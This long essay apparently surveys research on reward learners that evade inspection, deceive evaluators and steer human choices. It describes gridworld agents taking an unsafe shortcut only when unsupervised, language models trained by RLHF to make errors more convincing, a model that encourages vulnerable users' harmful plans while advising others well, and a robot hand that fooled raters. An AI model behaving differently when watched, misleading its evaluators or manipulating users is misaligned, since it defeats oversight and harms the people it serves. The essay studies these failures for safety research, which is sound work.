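| Policy | Reward the learner receives | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long path | 41 | 41 |
| Always take the short path | 32 | 17 |
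| Take the short path only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |

Leike and colleagues trained two standard reward learners with small networks for a million steps each. Both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent.

The designers called the marker a supervisor, but a "wet floor" sign with the same effect would have produced the same policy, just as a faulty fuse could stand in for the warehouse guard. The training gave more reward for behaving differently when the marker was present, and the researchers say that such failures were to be expected. They compare them to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. The car makers knew about the inspectors, but the learner in the grid needed no such knowledge.

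Random inspections are a possible remedy. If inspections happen with probability $p$ and the learner cannot tell when it is being inspected, the short path earns $47 - 30p$ on average, so the long path is better whenever $p$ is above 0.2. The remedy fails if anything the learner observes reveals the inspection, as happened in Ofria's first test.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the task without telling them about the rewards or the supervisor. Four models with no training on the task preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini, for instance, averaged 28.1 points with a hidden score of 13.4. Çağatan and Zhao count this as gaming the reward, but a model that behaves the same with and without a supervisor is not evading supervision.

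They then trained smaller models on the visible reward. A model with 14 billion parameters scored about 40 on the visible reward and about 25 on the hidden one. Under the table's payoffs, a model that always took the short path could not average more than 32, and one that always took the long path would have no gap between its scores. So the 14-billion-parameter model must usually have avoided the square under supervision and crossed it otherwise. In two of three runs, a model half that size scored only about 25, with a hidden score of about 10, so there is no sign that it had learned to tell the two situations apart. The larger model's training had not fully converged, so its scores may not be final.

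### How far training by reward shares the limits of selection

The resemblance between selection and training by reward can be exact. One simple learning rule multiplies the probability $\pi(a)$ of each action by a factor that grows with its reward $r(a)$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\, e^{\eta\, r(a)}.$$

Here $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Replacing $e^{\eta r(a)}$ with a survival rate gives the rule for the machines with covered cables. The match is only approximate for the learners in the gridworld, because they adjusted the weights of a network instead of separate probabilities.

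Selection needs many trials. Olsen estimates that barnyard grass took hundreds of generations to resemble rice. When a farmer pulls up a weed, the only effect on the population is that the plant leaves no more offspring, whichever trait gave it away. Training by reward can get more out of each trial because it can adjust every weight in a network according to which actions came before the reward. It may still need a great many trials, as it did for the adversaries in Go.

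The number of trials also limits what developers can select for by accident. Suppose they train 20 versions of a model, discard those that fail a safety test and release one that passes. This selects for passing the test, but 20 versions are unlikely to include one that passes in a way that arises by chance in only one version in a million.

Some learners need very few trials. Gallego had language models attempt the gridworld task, with a warning after each unsafe step. After every three episodes, the model wrote itself a new set of rules in plain English. Within nine episodes, agents built on Gemini 3 Flash were taking the long path every time, though agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 were less consistent. The warnings taught these agents to behave safely, but an agent warned only when an inspector caught it could presumably learn just as fast what the inspector catches. The agents probably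 learned this fast because the models already knew about hazards and rules from human text, so a learner that starts without that knowledge would be slower.

Selection also needs survivors, because if the staff had scrapped every machine, there would have been none left to copy. A reward learner can keep training after any number of failures, but some of its attempts must earn more reward than others. If the staff stop every machine at once, whatever its design, the rewards are all the same and training can't favour one design over another.

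Both processes rely on regularities that last. Lehman and colleagues give an example from an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, who tried to evolve networks that would learn which foods were poisonous. The researchers always alternated food and poison, and the evolved networks ignored the food itself and treated each item as the opposite of the last. The researchers fixed this by randomizing the order. An overseer who varies her inspections can likewise make a fixed way of evading them useless.

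Selection cannot prepare a population for a kind of inspection it has never undergone. A weed that looks like rice will get past a farmer who has never seen it before, because she looks for the same signs as earlier farmers did, but it may not get past an infrared camera. The gridworld learners have the same limitation, because their training prepared them for only one marker and one square.

However, this limit applies to fixed responses, and selection can also produce the ability to learn. Ellefsen and colleagues changed which foods were poisonous in every generation because this should favour networks that can learn during their lifetimes. Natural selection also produced human brains, which can anticipate inspectors they have never met. Training by reward can do something similar on a smaller scale. In the cooking game, learners that trained with many different partners formed estimates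 of new ones. An overseer who keeps changing her inspections therefore removes the regularities that a mindless population or a simple learner depends on, but she may also lead training to reward a learner for working out what kind of inspector it faces.

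## Learners that steer human choices and judgements

An adversary trained against a model of human choices may learn tricks that work only on the model. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested how well such tricks work on people. They trained one network to predict human choices, used reward to train a second network to exploit the first, and then recruited new participants to play against the second.

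### Training against a predictor of people

The simplest of their three tasks comes from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). A participant chooses between two squares 100 times, and after each choice a happy or sad face shows whether it earned a cent. The adversary decides beforehand which squares will pay. It tries to make the participant prefer one square, the target, but it has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each.

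The predictor is a recurrent network, like the learner in the cooking game. Its memory takes in the participant's last choice, the reward that followed and what is now on the screen. It uses this memory to calculate a probability for each possible next choice. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it with the same prediction loss as the chess networks, on the choices of 484 people who had done the task without the adversary.

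They then froze the predictor and used it as a simulated participant, because training the adversary directly on people would have taken too long and needed too many of them. The adversary received the predictor's memory and a count of the rewards the adversary had assigned so far, and was itself rewarded whenever the simulated participant chose the target. This is a one-player problem, like playing a game against a frozen opponent.

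In the test, the predictor no longer made choices and only tracked what each real participant did, so that the adversary could keep using the predictor's memory. The 157 new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the rewards had not swayed them (p < 0.001). The adversary had achieved 76.4% against the predictor, so its effect above chance was about three-quarters as large on people. Differences between the people who trained the predictor and those who took the test may explain some of the drop.

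Simulations show roughly how the adversary steered participants toward the target square. It assigned the target's rewards when the participant was likely to collect them, and used up the other square's rewards when the participant was unlikely to choose that square.

The second task tests self-control. Participants see 350 shapes and must press a key for the common kind and hold back for the rare kind, which makes up 10%. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes. It had trained against a predictor fitted to data from 770 people, and during the test it received no information about the participant's responses. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 made by people who saw the rare shapes at random times (p < 0.001). The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the earlier data had made more mistakes, but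 it spread them out enough that participants would not be on their guard.

The third task is a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, the participant receives 20 units and can send some of them to a trustee. The amount sent is tripled, and the trustee can return any portion of it. Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play with a trustee that repaid at random, and found that people generally invested more after a larger repayment. They fitted a predictor to these games and trained two adversaries against it to play the trustee. They rewarded one for its own earnings and the other for making the two players' totals as equal as possible.

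With 209 new participants, the selfish adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary did. It repaid generously at first, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. With another 155 participants, the fair adversary left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the random trustee or the selfish adversary did (p < 0.001 for both comparisons).

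### A model of a person or of a response pattern

A human trustee who behaved like this would probably be reasoning about the investor's trust. The adversary needed only the number of rounds left and the pattern that investments rise after repayments.

The predictors were also tiny. According to the study's supplement, the best size was ten recurrent cells for the choice task, eight for the self-control task and three for the trust game. A three-cell network can summarize how well recent investments have paid, but it has little capacity to represent what an investor believes about the trustee.

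The same method also works on simulated players that follow a simple algorithm. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a predictor to 1,000 players that used Q-learning, a rule that adjusts the estimated value of each option after every reward. An adversary trained against this predictor got the simulated players to choose the target 73.4% of the time. When the researchers swapped the adversaries, the one trained for people achieved only 55.2% against Q-learning, and the one trained for Q-learning achieved 58.1% against the predictor of people. Each adversary had learned how one population responds to rewards, but little that applied to learners in general.

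So the predictor is a model of a response pattern. In the choice task it could also hold something like a trait estimate, since its memory depended on the individual's history. In one simulation, the adversary exploited a player's tendency to alternate between the squares. In the self-control task, the adversary couldn't adapt to individuals and relied on what people do on average. Larger datasets should allow better predictors. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, recurrent networks captured variation in the choices of 862 people that basic learning models had missed. However, a model can predict a person's choices better without giving a better account of the person.

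An adversary may not need a trained predictor either. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) used a hand-written rule for the same two-square task that assumes people are drawn to regularity. The rule places rewards on the target in an orderly pattern and breaks off the pattern when the participant tries the other square. The 262 participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, though nobody has compared the two on the same people. The preference reduced participants' rewards. Those who chose the two squares about equally collected 28 on average, and the rest collected 24.6.

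Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that the hand-written rule beat every other entry in a competition with 3,521 participants. But the organizers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that quantitative models of choice were the most successful way to shape behaviour. The two findings are hard to reconcile, but the rule had an advantage over schedules fixed in advance because it could react to each participant's choices.

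In each of these cases, the researchers supplied information about people. Dezfouli and colleagues used choices made by hundreds of people, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues used a psychological hypothesis. The experiments show that a learner can steer people without a concept of a person, but not that it can do so without any information about how people behave.

### Evaluators who became worse at finding errors

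Dezfouli and colleagues set out to build adversaries, whereas developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make the models' answers more useful. RLHF rewards a model for human approval, but a convincing error can earn as much approval as a correct answer.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder for people to find in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a language model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a network trained to imitate human judgements. One version of the network learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another from their general preferences between chatbots' replies. In the second task, a model of the same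 size wrote short programs. It was rewarded for passing the two easiest available tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program. Correct verdicts earned higher pay. Neither group knew whether the output came from the model before or after training. The table gives percentages, except in the first column, which gives a change in percentage points. The last two columns cover only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training.

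| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Errors accepted, before | Errors accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models barely became more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they were not trying less hard. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the results don't depend on a few gullible individuals. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models' remaining errors misled people far less often.

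In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two problems that weaken the evidence. During training, the question-answering model received only the beginning of each passage, which they estimated was too little to determine the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

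Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training in one of the three setups, with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as reward rose. They did not repair the other two setups or repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, the shortening affected only about a third of the problems, so it is less clear how much it contributed there.

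*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that popular training software often shortens texts, and say they withheld the passage from the reward network to imitate evaluators who have no time to read it. They had not mentioned this choice in the original paper.

The tests with people still show that evaluators can become worse at judging a model after it has trained on a stand-in for their approval, but not that this usually happens when the model has the information it needs to be right. In the original setup, the model could hardly become more accurate, so training could improve little besides how convincing it sounded. The inspectors of the machine-designing learner could create the same situation by rewarding designs they couldn't check.

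### Targeting a small minority of users

Models can also be trained on their users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played users who talked to it about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics, and rated each conversation good or bad. Where these users rewarded harmful or dishonest answers, the model learned to give such answers within a few rounds of training.

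Most real users would not reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues reran the conversations about personal problems with only a small share of users who did. Even when these vulnerable users made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by background details in the conversation. They report that this worked even when the details didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

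The formula from the cooking game shows how little extra reward the model needed to learn to tell users apart. Suppose an answer earns 1 point if it suits the user's taste and 0 otherwise. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 0.98 points. One that can identify the 2% of users who prefer something else averages 1, a gain of only 0.02 points per conversation. The real ratings did not fit this scheme so neatly, but the model still learned to distinguish the users.

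The targeting also made the problem harder to detect. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in conversations about personal problems. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task it led to a less obvious form of deception.

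This behaviour requires at least a conditioned response to certain details in the text, and it may also involve an estimate of the user's traits. Williams and colleagues did not probe the model's internal activity, so it is unclear whether it does. When they asked the model to reason in writing before answering, it usually justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being, but such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

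No real users took part, so it is unclear how often people give feedback of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) provides some evidence from a commercial product. In April 2025, the company released an update to its model GPT-4o that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more flattering, validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It had done well in tests with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The company believes the ratings contributed to the change in behavior, but it had made several changes to the model at once, so the ratings' share of the effect is uncertain.

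### A robot hand that started from random movements

The language models in these studies had learned from vast amounts of human writing before they were rewarded for approval, and some models of similar size already track what a character in a story believes. Training for approval could draw on this earlier learning. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model could discover a better-rated answer only by happening to produce it, so a model that couldn't write a reassuring sentence would never have been rewarded for one. The studies therefore can't show whether a learner without knowledge of people would have learned to mislead them, or how much longer it would have taken.

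An earlier and much simpler case is more informative about that. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the learner did. A separate network filled in the rest by learning a reward $\hat{r}$ that explained their choices. In the notation of *B-Pref* (2021), it assumes that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^0$ with probability

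$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^0, a_t^0) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^1, a_t^1)}.$$

If the rewards in the first clip add up to 2 and those in the second add up to 1, the formula gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred. The learner received only the rewards and no information about who made the comparisons or why.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a learner that was supposed to grasp an object with a robot hand. Instead, it put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The learners in this project began by acting at random and had no human text or recordings of people to learn from, but this one still came to mislead the people who rated it.

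The formula suggests how this could happen. On a flat image, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. If raters preferred clips of a hand in front of the object to clips of a hand plainly out of place, the reward network would learn to score the preferred clips highly, and the policy would learn to produce that behaviour. Hovering in the right place is presumably easier than grasping, too. The policy didn't need to represent the raters, or even react to them, since no rater was present while the hand moved.

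This is an anecdote, and OpenAI does not report how often the trick appeared or how many raters it fooled. But it is a counterexample to the hope, expressed in *Thoughts on Human Models*, that a system with no model of its inspectors could not tailor its work to their judgement. The hand's policy had no such model, but the raters' own choices shaped its behaviour to suit their judgement.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. This simple repair was enough because the trick depended only on the missing depth in the image, which affected every rater. Williams and colleagues point out that a learner usually has no information about which paid rater will judge its work, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. Their own model could treat users differently because each conversation contained clues about the user. A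 learner that started from random movements might also treat raters differently if it could observe them, just as AlphaExploitem learned to distinguish styles of play from earlier poker hands. The robot-hand experiment gave the learner no opportunity to do this.

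## Attempts to keep knowledge of people out of an AI

The robot hand started with no information about people because nobody had a reason to supply it. Some researchers have proposed deliberately withholding such information from far more capable systems. They hope an AI could design a machine or a medicine while knowing too little about people to manipulate them.

### Proposals for an AI that doesn't model minds

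*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, which covers AI safety, describes an AI that may model minds only in a few approved ways. "Genie" is Arbital's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users. The behaviorist genie would be extremely good at understanding material objects and technology, but poor at understanding its programmers, other AIs and itself. The restriction is meant partly to keep it from manipulating its programmers and partly to prevent "mindcrime", in which an AI models a person in so much detail that the model itself could suffer.

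Arbital outlines two designs. In one, the AI detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and switches to an approved kind of model. In the other, the AI cannot improve itself, and its designers shape its abilities so that it is bad at modelling people. The switching design would need to reliably recognize every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model things that people only partly affect, which include almost everything in a city or a factory.

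*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) treats the genie as one case of a broader idea. An epistemic exclusion would keep an AI from modelling some part of reality, or let it do so only with methods too weak to give the best predictions. If the AI could modify itself, it would also have to not want to lift the restriction. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to do this.

Later proposals rely on the choice of training data. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes "STEM AI", which would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would also inspect its internal activity to make sure it was not thinking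 about anything else.

### Why ignorance might make inspection more reliable

Suppose a city wants an AI to design its transit system. The staff first run the AI on invented cities, and the designs look good. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that they should trust this result more if the AI has no model of people. The argument rests on four premises:

- The staff can judge how good a design looks, but they cannot directly measure how good it is.
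- Some bad designs look good.
- An AI with a model of the staff can find such designs more easily.
- An AI without one can make its designs look good mainly by making them good.

Suppose half of all designs are good, and a good design looks good 90% of the time. If a bad design from the ignorant AI looks good 10% of the time, the chance that a good-looking design is really good is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

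If the other AI's knowledge of the staff raises the 10% to 60%, the same calculation gives 0.6. The staff would find both AIs' designs equally attractive, but the other AI's designs would be bad four times as often.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The robot hand misled its raters without any model of them, because their approval determined its reward. The argument therefore also needs the condition that the inspectors' judgement plays no part in training. The essay describes a mild version of this problem, in which the staff reject a flawed design, adjust the AI and try again, so the whole process favours designs that get past them. It argues that this pressure is weaker than pressure within training because it acts less often. That seems right as long as the staff go through only a few versions.

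### Distance from manipulation

The essay also argues that builders should prefer a design that would still be fairly harmless if they got it slightly wrong, because the AI they build will probably differ somewhat from the one they intended. An AI with an accurate model of people may need only a small change to start using that model to manipulate them. In the essay's toy example, a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the AI's objective. An AI meant to satisfy human preferences would then work against them, while one meant to solve puzzles would merely avoid solving them.

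A sceptical comment on Arbital's page argues that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, something is already deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. The machine-designing learner supports this argument, since it can hide the stop button without thinking about anyone. Keeping an AI ignorant of people would still rule out evasion that depends on psychology, so it could limit the harm a faulty AI did.

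Keeping an AI ignorant of people also makes its reasoning harder to oversee. People can judge an AI by its results alone, for instance by checking a proof, without revealing much about themselves. But a good result can come from a dangerous way of thinking, so overseers may want to give feedback on how the AI reached it. That feedback reveals a lot about how people think. If designers withhold it, the AI has to discover its own way of reasoning, which people may find much harder to understand.

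A complete ban on modelling people may be easier to enforce than a partial one. Inspectors who look inside an AI might be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. If the AI is allowed to think about people, inspectors must instead tell legitimate thoughts about them from attempts at manipulation, which is probably harder. Both checks are difficult, partly because probes can do poorly at reading activity that changes a network's answer, as Huang and Chang found.

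Which risk is greater depends partly on the task and on the AI's ability. For an AI that works on physics, feedback on its reasoning might supply most of its information about people. For one that writes advertisements, the feedback would add little to what the task already reveals. An AI that pursued resources would have a reason to learn about the world outside its training, and a sufficiently capable one might learn about people very quickly.

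Hubinger identifies a similar weakness in STEM AI. An AI that considers only scientific problems might still create other models that consider more than those problems. Hubinger also doubts that STEM AI would be useful enough. It might cure major illnesses, but it could not help align other AIs with people, because its safety depends on not thinking about people. STEM AI might therefore make advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. *Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that it is unclear how to get from an AI that can prove theorems to a better future without using information about what people want.

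### The basement argument

Yudkowsky also raises the main doubt about whether an exclusion could work. His example is an AI that is very good at predicting everything in the world except what is in your basement. Since most facts are connected to many others, a simple attempt to build one would probably produce something that did the same job as a model of the basement without technically being one.

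Suppose the basement contains a kiln. The AI receives no information from the basement, but it has to predict the street's electricity use. When you fire the kiln, demand jumps and stays high for eight hours. To predict this well, the AI needs an internal quantity that rises at the jump and falls eight hours later. That quantity tracks the kiln, even though the AI has never received a picture or description of one.

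The reasoning is the same as for a chess player's skill. If past readings help only by indicating whether the kiln is on, the best forecast averages the forecasts for the kiln being on and off, weighted by how likely each state is given those readings. Removing every direct observation of the kiln from the training data doesn't change this forecast, so training still rewards the network for estimating whether the kiln is on. Similarly, the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that the policies of agents with many goals must encode how people affect the agents' plans, whether or not anything in those policies represents a person.

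Yudkowsky gives the mathematical example of an AI that must never know whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so it is divisible by 9, and it also equals 3 × (100 + 10 + 1). The AI would have to avoid any ordinary arithmetic that showed 333 is not prime.

He concedes that an exclusion may not need to be perfect. How much a substitute matters depends on the purpose of the exclusion. A crude substitute would not defeat an exclusion meant to prevent mindcrime, because an estimate of a person as crude as an estimate of whether a kiln is on would be far too simple to suffer. But if the exclusion is meant to keep the warehouse robot from evading its guard, an estimate of the risk of losing power near the fire exit may be enough to defeat it.

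### Leaks through tasks and objects

People also leave traces in the problems they set and the things they make. A transit system reveals how far its users will walk and when they travel. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that even a puzzle would probably reveal more about its designer if the designer adapted it from a practical human problem.

*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers how leaks of information about people would affect an AI that is supposed to answer questions honestly. Training might instead teach the AI to predict what a person would say, which scores well even when the person is wrong. Without a model of people, the AI would have no basis for those predictions, so it might have to answer honestly. But the essay argues that human artifacts would reveal which concepts people find natural, and that the training questions and answers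 would reveal how people see the world.

The essay compares the proposal to "security through obscurity", which means protecting a system by hiding how it works. This is a poor defence against an opponent that keeps getting better at working things out. The essay accepts that a moderate leak of knowledge about people might be harmless, but it prefers methods that would remain safe even if the AI had a good model of them.

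### Training a network to hide a fact

Another approach is to include the information in the input but train the network not to retain it. A comment published with *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* describes such methods as a game in which the network processes its input, an adversary tries to read a forbidden fact from the network's internal activity, and training adjusts the network so that the adversary fails.

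Let $z$ be the forbidden fact, $h$ the internal activity, and $q_\phi(z \mid h)$ the probability that the adversary gives to the true value of $z$. A typical objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; L(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log q_\phi(z \mid h)\right].$$

The first term is the network's loss on its ordinary task, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of hiding the fact. If the adversary is as good as possible, the second term falls as the mutual information between the fact and the activity falls:

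$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h).$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the fact before anyone looks at the activity, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

This can work for the speed of tonight's guard. If half of all guards are fast and half are slow, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. The activity contains the whole bit if an adversary can always read the speed correctly, and no information about the speed if the best adversary can do no better than chance.

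What humans are like, by contrast, is the same in every training example, so an adversary can learn the answer once and repeat it without looking at the network. $H(Z)$ is therefore zero, and so is the mutual information, even if the network contains a detailed theory of human psychology. Measuring what the network has learned would require repeating the entire training process in many worlds with different kinds of people.

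One option in the comment is to train the adversary to answer questions about people while giving it too little time or computing power to learn the answers itself. But a weak adversary may fail even though the network has stored the information, because the adversary cannot read the form in which it is stored.

### Pictures without people

The remaining approach is to remove people from the data before training. The AI might then never form a concept of people, and remain bad at dealing with them even after meeting them. It might lack the concept at first but form it after a little experience with people. Or features it learned for other purposes might act as a substitute. A test immediately after training can't distinguish an AI that will never learn the concept from one that would learn it quickly, so the most informative experiments go on to expose the AI to what its training left out.

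Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) built *PASS*, a set of 1.4 million photographs without people, mainly to protect privacy. They started with 100 million photographs from Flickr and kept those with a suitable licence. They used software to discard pictures containing faces or bodies, and limited the number from each photographer. Annotators spent three weeks checking what was left and flagged about 2% for removal.

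The researchers trained a network on these pictures without labels, then trained it further on tasks involving people, including detecting people and dense pose estimation, which means matching each visible part of a person to a point on a model of the body. They compared it with networks first trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection that includes people, or on a version of ImageNet from which software had removed them. The scores run from 0 to 100.

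| First training set | Detecting people | Dense pose |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55.5 | 65.0 |
| ImageNet without people | 55.4 | 64.8 |
| PASS | 55.5 | 64.9 |

The first stage of training was essential, because a network that began the pose task with random weights did not learn it at all, but including people in that stage made almost no difference. However, the second stage contained many labelled pictures of people, and Asano and colleagues say that nobody could learn a model of people from PASS, the dataset without people, alone. The experiment shows that leaving people out of the first stage did not limit what the network could eventually learn, but it does not show how quickly the network caught up.

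Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring this in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*. They removed every ImageNet picture in which either of two raters found a human or other primate face, including cartoons. They also dropped categories that had lost too many pictures, leaving 662,619 pictures in 736 categories. They trained two networks with different standard designs on this set, then replaced each network's final layers and trained the new layers on two tasks involving faces.

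In the first task, the network had to sort pictures into faces and 204 kinds of object, after training on only 70 examples of each. In the second, it had to identify 133 people after training on 250 pictures of each. The table gives the percentage of faces that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Recognizing a face as a face | Identifying the person |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ordinary training | 93.9 | 65.9 |
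| AlexNet, no faces | 86.5 | 69.3 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 96.0 | 59.8 |
| ResNet-18, no faces | 92.9 | 65.3 |

Seventy faces were enough for the networks to recognize most new ones, and the networks without early experience of faces were slightly better at telling people apart. The face-deprived AlexNet seems to have used features learned from objects as a substitute. It represented faces much as it represented objects, and its most face-sensitive channels responded equally to upright and upside-down faces, unlike those of the ordinary network. Xu and colleagues suggest that the object features were rich enough to describe faces as well.

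The deprived AlexNet also had two channels that responded more to faces than to any other category, though only 1.29 times as strongly as to the next one, compared with an average ratio of 3.63 in the ordinary network. A network can contain a face detector by accident, just as an untrained chess network can contain traces of a player's skill, so these channels shouldn't be taken as a concept of a face that formed without faces. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports about 250 face-selective units among the 43,264 in the last convolutional layer of a network with random weights, along with units selective for other objects.

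The best example here of a structure that failed to form properly comes from monkey brains. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes monkeys whose keepers wore masks for the animals' first year. The monkeys developed brain areas for hands and bodies but not for faces, and their face areas stayed weaker than those of other monkeys even after they began to see faces. Yet Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which monkeys raised without seeing faces could still tell faces apart, so the missing brain area did not mean that the ability was missing.

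All these experiments concern how people look. Recognizing a face requires no knowledge of what the person wants or believes, so the experiments show only how easily networks recover information about appearance.

### Text without dangerous knowledge

Filtering training text has produced the clearest cases of lasting ignorance. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list, 8% to 9% of the total. The filtered models scored near chance on a test that had them rate each possible answer separately, while their general knowledge seemed unaffected.

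The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments). Models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it lost their protection after less than a tenth as much training. Further training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back.

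In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. They filtered single words and phrases as well as whole documents, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for instance, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in the English documents it was trained on.

The largest model trained with the word-level filter, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering out whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The word-level filter also lowered scores on medical exams to around chance. Its effect grew with model size, so larger models did not make up for the filtering by inferring the missing medical knowledge from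 the rest of their training data.

But filtered models can learn the missing material later at modest cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect was again larger in larger models. Training on the withheld proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost $47 to $79 and used less than 0.5% as many tokens as the original training.

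Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that somebody with suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. These results fit the idea that a model forms such knowledge when exposed to relevant data, though it needs a fair amount of that data.

People would be much harder to filter out than medicine or viruses. In a comparison set that Asano and colleagues prepared without the step that removed people, 57% of the pictures contained them. Removing every mention of people from a text would still leave information about its author. Karvonen's chess networks estimated players' skill from moves alone, and a manual about pumps likewise contains evidence of what its writer knew and what the writer expected readers to misunderstand.

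### Inferring what the data leave out

A model may also be able to reconstruct a missing fact from many harmless ones. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by training GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places identified only by code names, such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden place, but together the distances were enough to determine its location.

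The trained models named the city correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also answer questions about its country and food. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, so the models had probably made the inference during training.

In another task, models saw only the results of individual coin tosses and had to work out how biased each coin was. They needed at least 122 tosses to distinguish a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with reasonable confidence. Their answers were often inaccurate, but in 22 of 24 cases the researchers could tell from a GPT-3.5 model's probabilities which of the two coins it had trained on. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

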